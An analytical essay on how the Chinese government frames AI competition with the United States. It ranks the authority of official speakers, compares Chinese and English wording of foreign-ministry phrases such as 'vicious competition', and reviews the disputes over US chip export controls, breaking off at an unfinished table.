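# How the Chinese government describes AI competition with the United States and argues against limits on AI

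## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the dispute is about

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and their governments disagree about how countries should deal with each other as it advances. Chinese officials say AI should not be a contest between great powers. They accuse the United States of fearmongering, "vicious competition", monopoly and containment, and make similar accusations against proposals to slow AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown and for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

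### Chips, models and what is at stake

Much of the dispute is about chips. Companies train and run frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, on large numbers of specialised chips, and the leading designer of those chips, Nvidia, is American. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, notes that most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips and that Chinese alternatives are one to two generations behind. The US government tries to preserve that lead with export controls, which restrict the sale abroad of listed goods or technology. These controls began as a narrow security measure and now cover chips, chipmaking machines, design software, memory and chemicals. The Chinese government restricts purchases too. After the US allowed sales of one Nvidia chip, the H200, Chinese companies still needed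 their own government's approval to buy it. When Graylin wrote, remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China.

The two countries' best models are close in ability, which makes each side more anxious about anything that might shift the balance. Graylin puts the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance well ahead of OpenAI and Google in video generation. In April 2026, Chinese models took four of the top six places in the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. By Graylin's figures, the American lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Graylin takes this as a sign that denying China chips does not preserve an American lead. That inference is shaky, because nobody knows how wide the gap would be without the controls, and Graylin concedes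 that the controls on chipmaking held Chinese firms back in the short term.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. They are also cheap. According to Graylin, the models Chinese companies released around Lunar New Year 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American models at roughly a tenth of the price. American security agencies attribute part of this progress to distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. China's commerce ministry calls that charge groundless.

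The common view in Washington is that a lead of a few months matters because the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" that may be permanent. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins." Graylin doubts that the race has a finish line and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. An army also can't use a model on the day it appears, since the Pentagon's accreditation for national security work can take more than a year. On this view, the larger gains are economic and go to whichever country gets AI into the most factories, clinics and offices. China already accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. The argument is unsettled, but governments are acting on their fears anyway. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy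 Institute said in a comment published by the Los Angeles Times that each country wants to make sure the other cannot get a technological chokepoint over it.

### Limits on pace, access and use

Proposals to limit AI differ in what they would limit. Limits on pace slow or pause the building of more capable AI systems, as Amodei's global slowdown would. Limits on access keep a country or company from obtaining chips, chipmaking equipment, computing services or models, as the American export controls do. Limits on use restrict what AI may be used for, for example by requiring that a human, not a machine, decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

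People on both sides switch between kinds of limit, and the arguments change when they do. A chip ban slows only the country it targets, whereas an agreed pause would slow every country that joined. A government can therefore object to a chip ban without taking a position on a pause, and it can reject both while supporting strict rules on weapons. Amodei's essay combined a limit on pace with a limit on access, and the spokesman's complaint about "confrontation" doesn't make clear which he meant. Lee describes how the difficulty looks from Beijing, asking what China's cooperation on frontier AI safety would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting China's computing power.

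### Whose words commit the government

News reports often use "Beijing" to refer to speakers of very different standing. Scholars of Chinese politics have an old method for telling them apart. Alice Miller, in *Valedictory*, her last essay for the journal China Leadership Monitor, traces it to wartime analysts of Nazi propaganda. They assumed that the regime controlled the media centrally and used them to advance its policies, so analysts could infer what the leaders wanted from what was published. Miller thinks the assumption still holds for the politically important parts of the Chinese press, despite the growth of commercial publishing. China also has an "internal" (内部) press with restricted circulation, where officials and experts can argue over a policy before a decision is made. The public press then publishes the "line", the position that everyone must repeat.

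The repetition can be exact. Miller's example is the "four modernizations", a slogan that Premier Zhou Enlai introduced in 1964. For years Chinese media listed them in the order agriculture, industry, science and technology, and defence. In February 1981 industry moved to first place without explanation, and every list after that used the new order. A change in a stock phrase is therefore worth noticing, though readers usually have to guess what it means.

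Miller's rule for ranking speakers is that the authority of a comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy, as The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) relates. Applied to the people and bodies that talk about AI, the rule gives roughly this order:

| Voice | Typical form | How far it commits the government |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the central leadership | Speeches, plans, laws, white papers | Furthest; officials below must follow |
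| People's Daily, speaking as a newspaper | Editorials, then "commentator" articles | Far; it speaks for the Party's Central Committee |
| Ministers | Speeches and signed articles, some in Qiushi | Firmly, within the minister's own field |
| Foreign, commerce and defence ministries | Formal statements | Firmly, for the ministry concerned |
| The same ministries' spokespersons | Briefing answers, written answers | Lightly; they record a position |
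| Xinhua, and signed pieces in People's Daily | News commentary | Little, unless the leadership authorised the text |
| Global Times | Editorials and opinion | Hardly at all |
| Advisers and professors | Interviews, papers | Not at all |

The clearest recent example of a top-level statement on AI is Xi's keynote speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. A spokesman relayed it the same day in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). White papers from the State Council, China's cabinet, also outrank a ministry spokesperson's comments on them. An article in Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's theory journal, carries roughly the rank of its author.

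The weight of a ministry's statement depends on what the ministry is responsible for. The commerce ministry runs China's trade policy, including its export controls, so its written answers to reporters carry the most weight on chips and market access. The defence ministry speaks for the armed forces. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence and seldom speaks in public about technology policy, but its minister has written an article calling for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Because the article is a minister's considered text about limits inside China, it is better evidence of domestic policy than a spokesman's remark about an American essay.

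The foreign ministry's statements have their own order of rank. The highest is a statement in the name of the Chinese government, followed by one in the name of the ministry, then a spokesperson's stand-alone remarks, and last an answer at the daily briefing. The ministry lists the last two separately on its website. In October 2024, for instance, it issued stand-alone remarks on an American arms sale to Taiwan worth almost two billion dollars, evidently because it did not want to wait for a reporter to ask. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021), a guide to Chinese military threats, also has readers check early on whether the foreign or defence ministry, or someone above them, has issued a statement. Its checklist was designed for the use of force, so not all of it applies to a dispute about technology, but the question of rank does.

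The press causes the most confusion. People's Daily prints editorials that give the Central Committee's position alongside articles that give only their writers' views. Articles signed "Zhong Sheng" (钟声) fall in between. The pen name sounds like "voice of China", and the paper's international staff appear to use it. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, who has worked with Miller's scheme, first called these articles "quasi-authoritative" but later classed them as non-authoritative, though more prominent than other comment in that category.

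Global Times belongs to People's Daily but depends on sales, and Miller, whom The China Project quotes by way of Swaine, judges that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. Foreign papers still quote it because it comments quickly and fiercely. In 2016 The Guardian ran a headline about China taking Taiwan by force, based on one of its editorials. In a milder case, the Los Angeles Times covered Amodei's essay with an Associated Press report that had a subheading saying Beijing accuses the United States of holding it back. The first evidence given was a Global Times editorial, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China. The commerce ministry's complaint, further down, was about monopoly, so the talk of containment in that report came from the newspaper and not the ministry.

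Others give Global Times more weight. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, argues that the propaganda system has used the newspaper to send deliberately vague signals, and that readers are meant to be unsure of its standing. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist interviewed by The China Project, reads such early commentary as a sign of domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow. On either reading, the newspaper is useful for judging what one may say in China, but it cannot establish what the government has decided, because its signals are designed to be deniable.

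It is harder to tell whom advisers speak for. Some work for institutes that belong to a ministry. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Research Source Sheet* (2017) lists the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations as a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, and the China Institute of International Studies as part of the foreign ministry. Such an affiliation suggests whom a scholar talks to, but doesn't show that the scholar speaks for the ministry. Miller leaves open whether expert articles reflect a view within the leadership or are closer to American op-eds, with no political importance until a leader takes them up. Miller adds from experience that contacts who claim to know what goes on in the leadership compound usually don't, and that those who decline to talk about it probably do.

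On the American side, too, Amodei runs a company and does not speak for the US government. The day after his essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. A Chinese response to Amodei is therefore not a response to US policy on the pace of development, although his essay and US policy are broadly aligned on chips.

### How a briefing answer comes about

Most of the Chinese statements on AI that reach foreign readers come from the foreign ministry's daily briefing, one of the ministry's lowest-ranking forms of statement. The ministry set up its spokesperson system in 1983 and is the only Chinese government department that briefs reporters every working day, according to Xinhua's *New FM spokesperson Guo Jiakun hosts press briefing*. Guo Jiakun, who later answered the question about Amodei, told the state newspaper China Daily that the ministry held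 230 briefings in 2024 and took more than 2,500 questions, or about eleven per briefing.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 3, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an ordinary briefing. Guo took eleven questions, five from Chinese outlets and six from foreign ones. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, asked him to "share more information" about Xi's visit to Egypt, and he answered with several paragraphs. When Reuters asked whether officials had identified the dead in a flood, he referred the reporter to the regional authorities. When Agence France-Presse asked about ships near Taiwan, he said only that this was not a question about foreign affairs. The transcript includes one more exchange, about a Korean art exhibition, which someone unnamed reportedly raised "after the press conference". The ministry can evidently publish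 answers to questions that no reporter asked in the room.

Friendly questions at press conferences can also help the government make its case. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026) records that CCTV asked about claims that China was using the Shanghai conference to gain dominance in "major-country competition" over AI, and about an article in The Economist that called Chinese open-source AI a trap. The question laid out the case against China at some length, and the spokesman could then rebut it. It is unknown whether CCTV and the ministry had agreed on the question beforehand.

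Officials draft the replies in private, but spokespersons appear to work from a prepared text. Goldkorn (2023), in *Editor's note for July 18, 2023*, describes them as masters of the stock answer but recalls an exception. In November 2022, a Reuters reporter asked Zhao Lijian whether public anger might lead China to end its zero-COVID policy, and Zhao, who had no stock answer, shuffled papers for half a minute. The government relaxed the policy the following week. Zhao's lack of an answer while the policy was changing fits Miller's account of public statements as the last step of a decision. Other official press events are even more controlled. Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025) describes the minister's 90-minute press conference that March as pre-scripted, and a notice from the State Council Information Office (2026)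 invites journalists to e-mail their questions before its press conference.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then publishes the exchange in Chinese and English, and the two versions do not always match. In December 2023 a Bloomberg reporter asked about a Party conference on foreign policy. In the ministry's English text, *On the new journey, major-country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics* (2023), the question is long and conversational, with a "just wanted to ask" and a "for example". Its Chinese text, *中国特色大国外交将进入一个可以更有作为的新阶段* (2023), condenses the question to one sentence of context and three short queries without losing any substance. But with a loaded phrase such as "fearmongering", the choice of English word can change how strong the charge sounds.

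A single answer at a press briefing is therefore weak evidence of policy. A reporter often chooses the subject, the reply is seldom longer than a few sentences, and it gives no one instructions. By contrast, plans assign tasks to particular agencies, laws bind companies, and leaders' speeches show officials throughout the system what position to take. Briefings are better evidence when many are read together. Mochtak and Turcsanyi (2021), in *Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives*, collected almost 23,000 questions and answers from 2002 to 2020 and recommend them as a source on China's official positions and diplomatic narratives. A phrase that recurs in briefings for months and also appears in Xi's speeches is very probably the official position, but one that appears only once, in reply to a question about an American's essay, may not be.

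## The words of the accusations and what they mean

Chinese officials describe American conduct on AI with a small set of phrases, most of which they had already used about trade, alliances or telecoms equipment. Chinese readers know roughly what kind of behaviour each phrase condemns, but the English translations vary between outlets and sometimes depart from the Chinese.

| Chinese | Literal translation | Usual official English | What it accuses a rival of |
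|---|---|---|---|
| 威胁叙事 | threat narrative | fearmongering | Describing China, or AI, as a danger |
| 恶性竞争 | malignant competition | vicious competition | Competing in a way that harms everyone |
| 零和思维, 零和博弈 | zero-sum thinking, zero-sum game | zero-sum mentality, zero-sum game | Treating another country's gain as one's own loss |
| 阵营对抗 | camp confrontation | bloc confrontation | Sorting countries into hostile groups |
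| 以意识形态划线 | drawing lines by ideology | drawing ideological lines | Choosing partners by political system |
| 泛化国家安全 | over-generalising national security | overstretching national security | Calling ordinary trade or research a security matter |
| 双重标准 | double standards | double standards | Condemning in others what one does oneself |
| 科技霸权 | science-and-technology hegemony | technological hegemony | Using a technological lead to hold others down |

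A few examples can't establish how often officials use each phrase about AI. Mochtak and Turcsanyi's collection of briefing exchanges is the obvious place to count, but it stops in 2020. It could help date older uses of the phrases, but it can't show how often they appear in the current dispute.

### Threat narratives

The complaint behind 威胁叙事 ("threat narrative") predates the term. Since the 1990s, Chinese officials have objected to what they call the "China threat theory" (中国威胁论), the argument that a richer and stronger China will endanger its neighbours and the United States. "Narrative" suggests a story told for a purpose rather than a theory that can be refuted. On 14 September 2026, Guo Jiakun paired it with the verb 散播 ("spread"), which Chinese speakers also use for rumours.

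Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) translates the phrase as "fear-mongering", and The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) uses "fearmongering". Both translations convey the tone fairly, but they hide an ambiguity in the Chinese, which doesn't specify the threat. A "threat narrative" about AI could be the claim that China's AI endangers America or that AI endangers everybody.

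Accounts of the reporter's question differ. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the answer from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the reporter mentioned the calls by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for companies to slow down frontier development, and Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would put American national security at risk. Two state television reporters, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, summarised the question as one about American AI companies calling Chinese AI a threat to the United States, and left out the calls for a slowdown.

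If state television's summary is right, Guo was rejecting a claim about China. In Xinhua's fuller version, his phrase "all kinds of threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事) could include warnings about AI itself. The narrower reading fits the government's other statements better, because Chinese leaders also warn about AI and a general accusation of fearmongering would apply to them too. But Guo's sentence doesn't rule out the broader reading.

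### Vicious competition at home

恶性竞争, officially translated as "vicious competition", is primarily a phrase from Chinese economic policy. The adjective 恶性 means "malignant", as in a malignant tumour, and also appears in the ordinary Chinese for "vicious circle" (恶性循环). As in "vicious circle", it suggests a process that keeps making itself worse, whether or not anyone involved means harm. An English reader may instead take "vicious competition" to mean savage competition.

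Typically, many provincial governments back the same promising industry, and their factories together can make more than customers will buy. Companies cut prices to keep the plants running, and rivals have to follow. Profits disappear, but local government support keeps weak firms alive, so the surplus persists. In July 2024 the Politburo, the body of senior leaders that sets Party policy, called for preventing "involution-style" vicious competition ("内卷式"恶性竞争). "Involution" (内卷) is the popular Chinese word for a contest in which everyone works harder and no one gets ahead.

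The government has applied the same worry to AI. In August 2025, days after it published a plan to speed up the use of AI, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, told reporters that officials would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition". Fortune reported that Zhang also warned against a "follow-the-crowd" approach and said that provinces should build on their own industries and resources and avoid duplicating one another's work. Xi had cautioned against excessive local investment in AI a month earlier. Policymakers had in mind the electric vehicle industry, where overcapacity had helped push prices down across the economy.

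"Disorderly" (无序) is a milder word than "malignant". It implies poor coordination, which Zhang proposed to improve. Zhang didn't say which part of the industry had too much investment, although data centres were the most likely candidate. The warning also didn't call for slowing the development of more capable systems. At the same briefing, the commission promised more support for private companies and hoped for more "dark horses", probably a reference to the start-up DeepSeek. Fortune's report describes a government that wanted to reduce waste without slowing overall progress.

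### What changes when the rival is foreign

Inside China, the officials who condemn "vicious competition" have authority over the competitors. The planning agency can tell two provinces not to build the same thing, and regulators can examine whether a company sells below cost. Nobody has such authority over both China and the United States. A Chinese spokesman who uses the phrase about their competition represents one side, so a term that describes a market problem at home becomes an accusation against the other side.

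It also becomes vaguer. Guo named no conduct on 14 September that would count as vicious. An essay that a top Chinese security official had published two days earlier gives a better idea of what officials have in mind. It accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation, The Korea Times reported. On this view, the offence is holding a rival back instead of trying to outdo it.

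The phrase is therefore a criticism of one way of competing, not of competition itself. The Chinese government treats AI as a source of growth and a critical area of competition with the United States, so if it objected to competition in general, it would be condemning its own plans. An official can consistently denounce vicious competition and promote Chinese AI companies, as long as there is a real difference between winning customers and obstructing a competitor. Chip controls are fairly clearly obstruction, since their purpose is to keep a product from a buyer, but a company head's warning about Chinese capabilities is harder to classify.

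American officials could make the same charge against China. Vice President JD Vance complained in February 2025 that authoritarian governments subsidise cheap technology for export. In Chinese domestic policy, subsidised sales below cost are close to the textbook case of 恶性竞争. Chinese companies' models are much cheaper than American ones, though this does not prove that they are sold below cost, because the companies may have found cheaper ways to train and run them. But if the domestic test applies abroad, it applies to Chinese companies as well as American ones.

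The domestic meaning is also hard to reconcile with outright opposition to a slowdown. When provinces duplicate each other's investment, Chinese planners ask them to coordinate. Someone who thought that American and Chinese companies were caught in the same kind of spiral might recommend that the two governments agree on restraint. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came close to this at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, when he warned that if "reckless competition among countries" in AI continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark. MIRI, an American research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate, so its selection leans that way. Still, Ding far outranks a spokesman,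 and the quoted sentence blames countries in general, whereas Guo was replying to an American. Ding proposed robust rules discussed under the United Nations, which needn't limit the pace of development.

### One sentence, two Chinese words

On 14 September, Xinhua reported that Guo had said 恶性竞争, "vicious competition", while Zhu and Wang, for state television, reported 恶意竞争, "malicious competition". The rest of the sentence is nearly identical in both reports.

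恶意 means ill will or malicious intent, and it appears in the Chinese terms for malware and hostile takeovers. Competition can be malignant without any ill will, as in a price war between companies that are all trying to survive, but calling it malicious implies that at least one competitor intends harm.

State television's version appeared first. The business news site Yicai, crediting state television for the remarks from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had published 恶意 by 3:36 that afternoon. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao also printed 恶意, in *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. Xinhua published its Chinese report at 9:57 that evening and its English report, with "vicious competition", about half an hour later. The next morning, a local newspaper in Chuzhou reprinted Xinhua's text of the ministry's answer, with 恶性.

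In English the split looks like this:

| Outlet | First charge | Charge about competition | Effect on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "Fear-mongering" | "vicious competition" | "hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" |
| The Korea Times | "Fearmongering" | "vicious competition" | "disrupt the process of global AI governance" |
| Global Times | "spreading threat narratives" | "malicious competition" | "disrupt global AI governance" |

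Global Times stayed closer to the Chinese on the first charge, and its "malicious" matches state television's wording. Xinhua added the word "sound", whereas in the Chinese Guo speaks only of disturbing the "process" (进程) of governance. The addition implies that there is a right kind of AI governance and that the people Guo criticises are obstructing it.

Xinhua's 恶性 (*èxìng*, "vicious") is probably the wording the ministry wanted. It sounds like 恶意 (*èyì*, "malicious"), so a reporter could easily mishear one as the other. State television's text uses 应该 for "should", which is slightly more conversational than Xinhua's 应. This suggests that its reporters were writing down speech and that Xinhua worked later from a tidied text. "Vicious" also fits the end of the sentence better. Guo concluded that such behaviour serves no one's interest, which is what Chinese officials mean by 恶性竞争, whereas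 malicious competition might benefit the competitor. Guo may also have said 恶意 and someone corrected it afterwards. Either way, a foreign analyst who bases an argument on "malicious" is relying on a word that Xinhua didn't print.

### Zero-sum thinking and rival camps

"Zero-sum" comes from game theory, where it describes a game in which one player's winnings exactly equal the others' losses. In Chinese diplomacy it usually appears with "Cold War mentality". In a speech in Moscow in March 2013, Xi described both as old frameworks in which some people's minds were still stuck. A People's Daily commentary of 14 July 2026 applied the term to AI, calling for "discarding the narrow thinking of zero-sum games" (零和博弈) so that all countries could share the technology's benefits. The byline, Huan Yu Ping (2026), is apparently a pen name, since it sounds like "world commentary". The article appeared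 three days before Xi's speech in Shanghai and matches the official vocabulary, but as signed commentary it commits the government to little.

The accusation implies that zero-sum thinking is a bad habit a government could drop if it chose. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" is an example of such thinking. Whether it is mistaken depends on whether a lead in AI brings lasting military power, which is still unsettled. If it does, the contest would be close to zero-sum in that respect, and calling the idea narrow would not refute it.

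Chinese officials expect zero-sum thinking to lead to "camp-based confrontation" (阵营对抗), a phrase that recalls the division of the world into two camps after 1945. Xi used it in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in a speech that proposed a Global Security Initiative and rejected "group politics and bloc confrontation". Chinese officials use it mainly to criticize American alliances. A state television reporter applied it to AI in a question to the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning on 5 June 2026. The reporter said that some Western media saw the AI race turning into a Chinese-American contest that might deepen bloc confrontation in technology, but that companies from the two countries were working together on models and robots. Mao did not repeat the phrase. She replied that AI shouldn't belong to the big powers or turn into a fight between them. Her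 reply is one of the clearest short statements of the Chinese position, and it also shows how translation can change such a statement.

### Mao Ning's reply in Chinese and English

The official English translation of the reply is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). State media published other translations the same day, including Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) and a more literal one in China Daily, Zhao's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (2026). The Chinese text here follows a Xinhua report of the ministry's reply.

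| Chinese | Literal translation | Ministry | Xinhua's other version | China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 新课题 | a new topic or problem | "a new frontier" | "a new challenge" | "a new issue" |
| 不是大国的专利 | is not the patent of big countries | "should not be owned by major countries" | "not the exclusive domain of major countries" | "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" |
| 更不应滑向竞争对抗 | still less should it slide towards competition and confrontation | "still less dominated by contest and rivalry" | "nor should it slide into an arena of confrontation" | "still less should it slide into competition and confrontation" |

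The ministry's English version is the most positive. In Chinese, Mao calls AI a problem that humanity has to face together (共同面对). The ministry translates this as "a new frontier for all humanity", which leaves out the problem and the need to face it. The Chinese therefore contains more signs that China takes the risks of AI seriously than the official English does.

专利 literally means "patent", but in everyday Chinese it also means something that only certain people may have. Mao said that AI is not the special property of big countries. The ministry changed "is not" to "should not be" and made the point about ownership. The word "monopoly" in the headline of Xinhua's translation also shifts the meaning, because Chinese officials have a separate, more accusing word for monopoly, 垄断, which Mao didn't use.

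The end of the sentence matters most for the accusations. 滑向, "slide towards", describes a drift that one might still stop, without identifying who is causing it. The ministry's translation, "dominated by", loses the sense of movement. 竞争对抗 puts "competition" directly beside "confrontation" with no "and" between them, so Mao may be objecting to both, or to confrontational competition. In China Daily's translation, Mao objects to both, and in Xinhua's, only to confrontation. The ministry's "contest and rivalry" is the broadest translation, and would make the sentence a rejection of national competition in AI as such. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "vicious competition", which makes sense only if some competition is acceptable. Either the spokespeople's position varies with the occasion or, more probably, the translator chose a pair of English nouns that read smoothly.

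By the evening, state media were using the official English wording. The ministry's transcript is timed at 6:26 p.m., eight minutes after China Daily's article, and at 10:26 p.m. Xinhua published a second English report, *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), with the ministry's wording. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) uses the official English in the body, but the summary embedded in the web page still says Mao rejected AI as "a tool for competition and confrontation". That phrase is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

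The ministry's English translation also softened the state television reporter's question. The reporter asked in Chinese about 中美争霸, "China and the US fighting for hegemony", which the ministry translated as "a contest between China and the U.S." The Chinese phrase implies that both countries seek hegemony, an ambition Chinese officials usually attribute to the United States alone.

### Ideological lines and overstretched security

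Guo's reply to Vance combined several accusations. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance claimed that authoritarian regimes used AI to control their citizens and subsidised cheap exports. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reports Guo's answer at a briefing on 12 February. He said that China took AI safety and security seriously and wanted developing countries to have better access to AI. He then objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference", "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology.

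Chinese leaders first spoke of drawing ideological lines (以意识形态划线) as something they promised not to do themselves. In the 1980s they stopped judging other countries by how socialist they were, and said that China's relations would no longer depend on another state's political system. After 2020 officials used the phrase to criticize American talk of democracies competing with autocracies. The accusation fits Vance's reference to "authoritarian regimes", which is a category of political system, but not his claims about surveillance and subsidies, which concern conduct and are true or false regardless of ideology. Global Times' account of Guo's answer contains no direct reply to either claim.

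The phrase "overstretching national security" (泛化国家安全) became common in the disputes over the telecoms company Huawei and the video app TikTok, when Washington treated Chinese equipment and software as security risks. 泛化 means to generalise, usually too much. Of the phrases on the list, this one now has the most authority on AI because Xi has used it. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports that he repeated China's objection to the "overstretching" of national security concerns in his Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026. A spokesman had used the phrase seventeen months earlier, and its repetition by the leader shows that it is settled policy.

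Some advisers make a stronger accusation. In a Chinese article that East View Press published in English, the law professor Zhang Linghan referred to the "abuse" of the concept of security. "Abuse" implies bad faith, while "overstretching" can result from bad judgement alone. Both terms imply that security has a proper extent and that the United States has exceeded it. That is difficult to establish for AI chips, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a military system. China also defines security broadly. The "comprehensive" view of national security that Xi introduced in 2014 covers the economy, culture, technology and the environment, among other fields. An American company shut out of the Chinese market on security grounds could make the same complaint.

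State media described the exchange with Vance in harsher terms than Guo had used. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told Global Times that hegemony was the main barrier to AI progress. A China Daily commentary referred to American fear of a "Chinese AI threat" and to AI as a battlefield in a new Cold War. Guo had mentioned neither hegemony nor the Cold War in the remarks Global Times reported.

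### Double standards and hegemony

To accuse a rival of double standards (双重标准) is to say that it breaks its own rule, without disputing the rule. Chinese officials have made this accusation for decades about human rights and terrorism, arguing that Western governments excuse in their friends what they condemn in China. The commerce ministry made it about export controls in October 2025, when Washington protested against Chinese restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and much electronic equipment. The ministry pointed out that American controls on chips had gone on for years and covered many more products.

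The charge often appears without the phrase. At the June 2026 briefing, Mao called it "ironic" that the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States and four allies, had accused China of spying. China Daily, in its commentary on Vance, also found it ironic that an American official would warn that others were "weaponizing" AI. Such replies can show that a government is inconsistent, but they don't answer the original accusation. For example, the Five Eyes' claims about Chinese recruiters could be true even if its members also spy on China.

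Hegemony (霸权) is the strongest and oldest of these accusations. Its first character, 霸 (*ba*), referred to strongmen in ancient China who dominated other states by force, and in Chinese political writing the word is always an insult. In the 1970s Chinese leaders used it mostly against the Soviet Union. The United States even agreed with China, in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, that neither country should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. Technological hegemony (科技霸权) is a newer version of the accusation. The foreign ministry's February 2023 paper on American hegemony included a chapter on it and criticised American controls in several fields, including AI.

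Officials often make the same point in less drastic words. In *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, the Chinese delegation told the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, in 2025 that a few countries must not monopolise (垄断) the development and governance of AI, adding the proverb that a single flower does not make a spring. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that Guo urged the United States in April 2026 to stop "technological coercion", after American officials accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories. Coercion is an act, so one can ask for evidence of a particular threat or penalty, but hegemony is a position that a government holds and abuses, and a country with a large enough lead may find the charge hard to disprove whatever it does. Different officials can call the same American chip rule coercive, monopolistic or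 hegemonic, and the disputes over chips and models give them occasion to use all three words.

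## Accusations in the disputes over chips, models and access

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build frontier models for military and civilian purposes. The civilian aim is relevant to Chinese officials' claim that Washington uses security as an excuse to hold back an economic rival. The United States has since expanded the controls, cut them back and expanded them again, while the Chinese replies have changed much less.

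### Chip controls and the Chinese replies

In October 2023 BIS also barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule didn't expressly cover rented computing time. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in a data centre abroad.

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office, would have sorted countries into tiers. America's closest allies could have bought chips without limit and most other countries would have faced a cap, while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea remained shut out, according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the rule the next day. In China's Ministry of Foreign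 Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025), he notes that the commerce ministry has already responded and argues that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy". He said Washington was giving access to countries that were "close" and barring "the rest", and that its real purpose was to deprive "developing countries, including China" of the right to progress.

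"Barring" overstated the rule, since most countries would have faced a cap, not a ban. But Guo had a stronger case here than in most later disputes, because the rule would have limited dozens of countries that had no part in the quarrel with China. American companies and allies protested too, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Guo's phrase "developing countries, including China" also helped his case by grouping the countries facing a cap with the country that the controls were chiefly meant to stop.

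Other replies make much the same accusations. In September 2025 BIS added Chinese semiconductor and biotechnology companies, among others, to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to obtain American technology. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused Washington of overstretching national security and abusing export controls. After another round of listings in October, MOFCOM repeated both charges and added "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying one country's law to conduct in another. Readers can learn little from such wording about how much a particular listing hurt.

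The United States then loosened its policy for one chip, Nvidia's H200. Trump announced in December 2025, after meeting Xi, that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began to judge applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers and that a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

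### The chip rules now

BIS tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. The new rule took effect three days later and formally repealed most of the unenforced diffusion rule.

| What a Chinese company might want | American rule since 19 November 2026 |
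|---|---|
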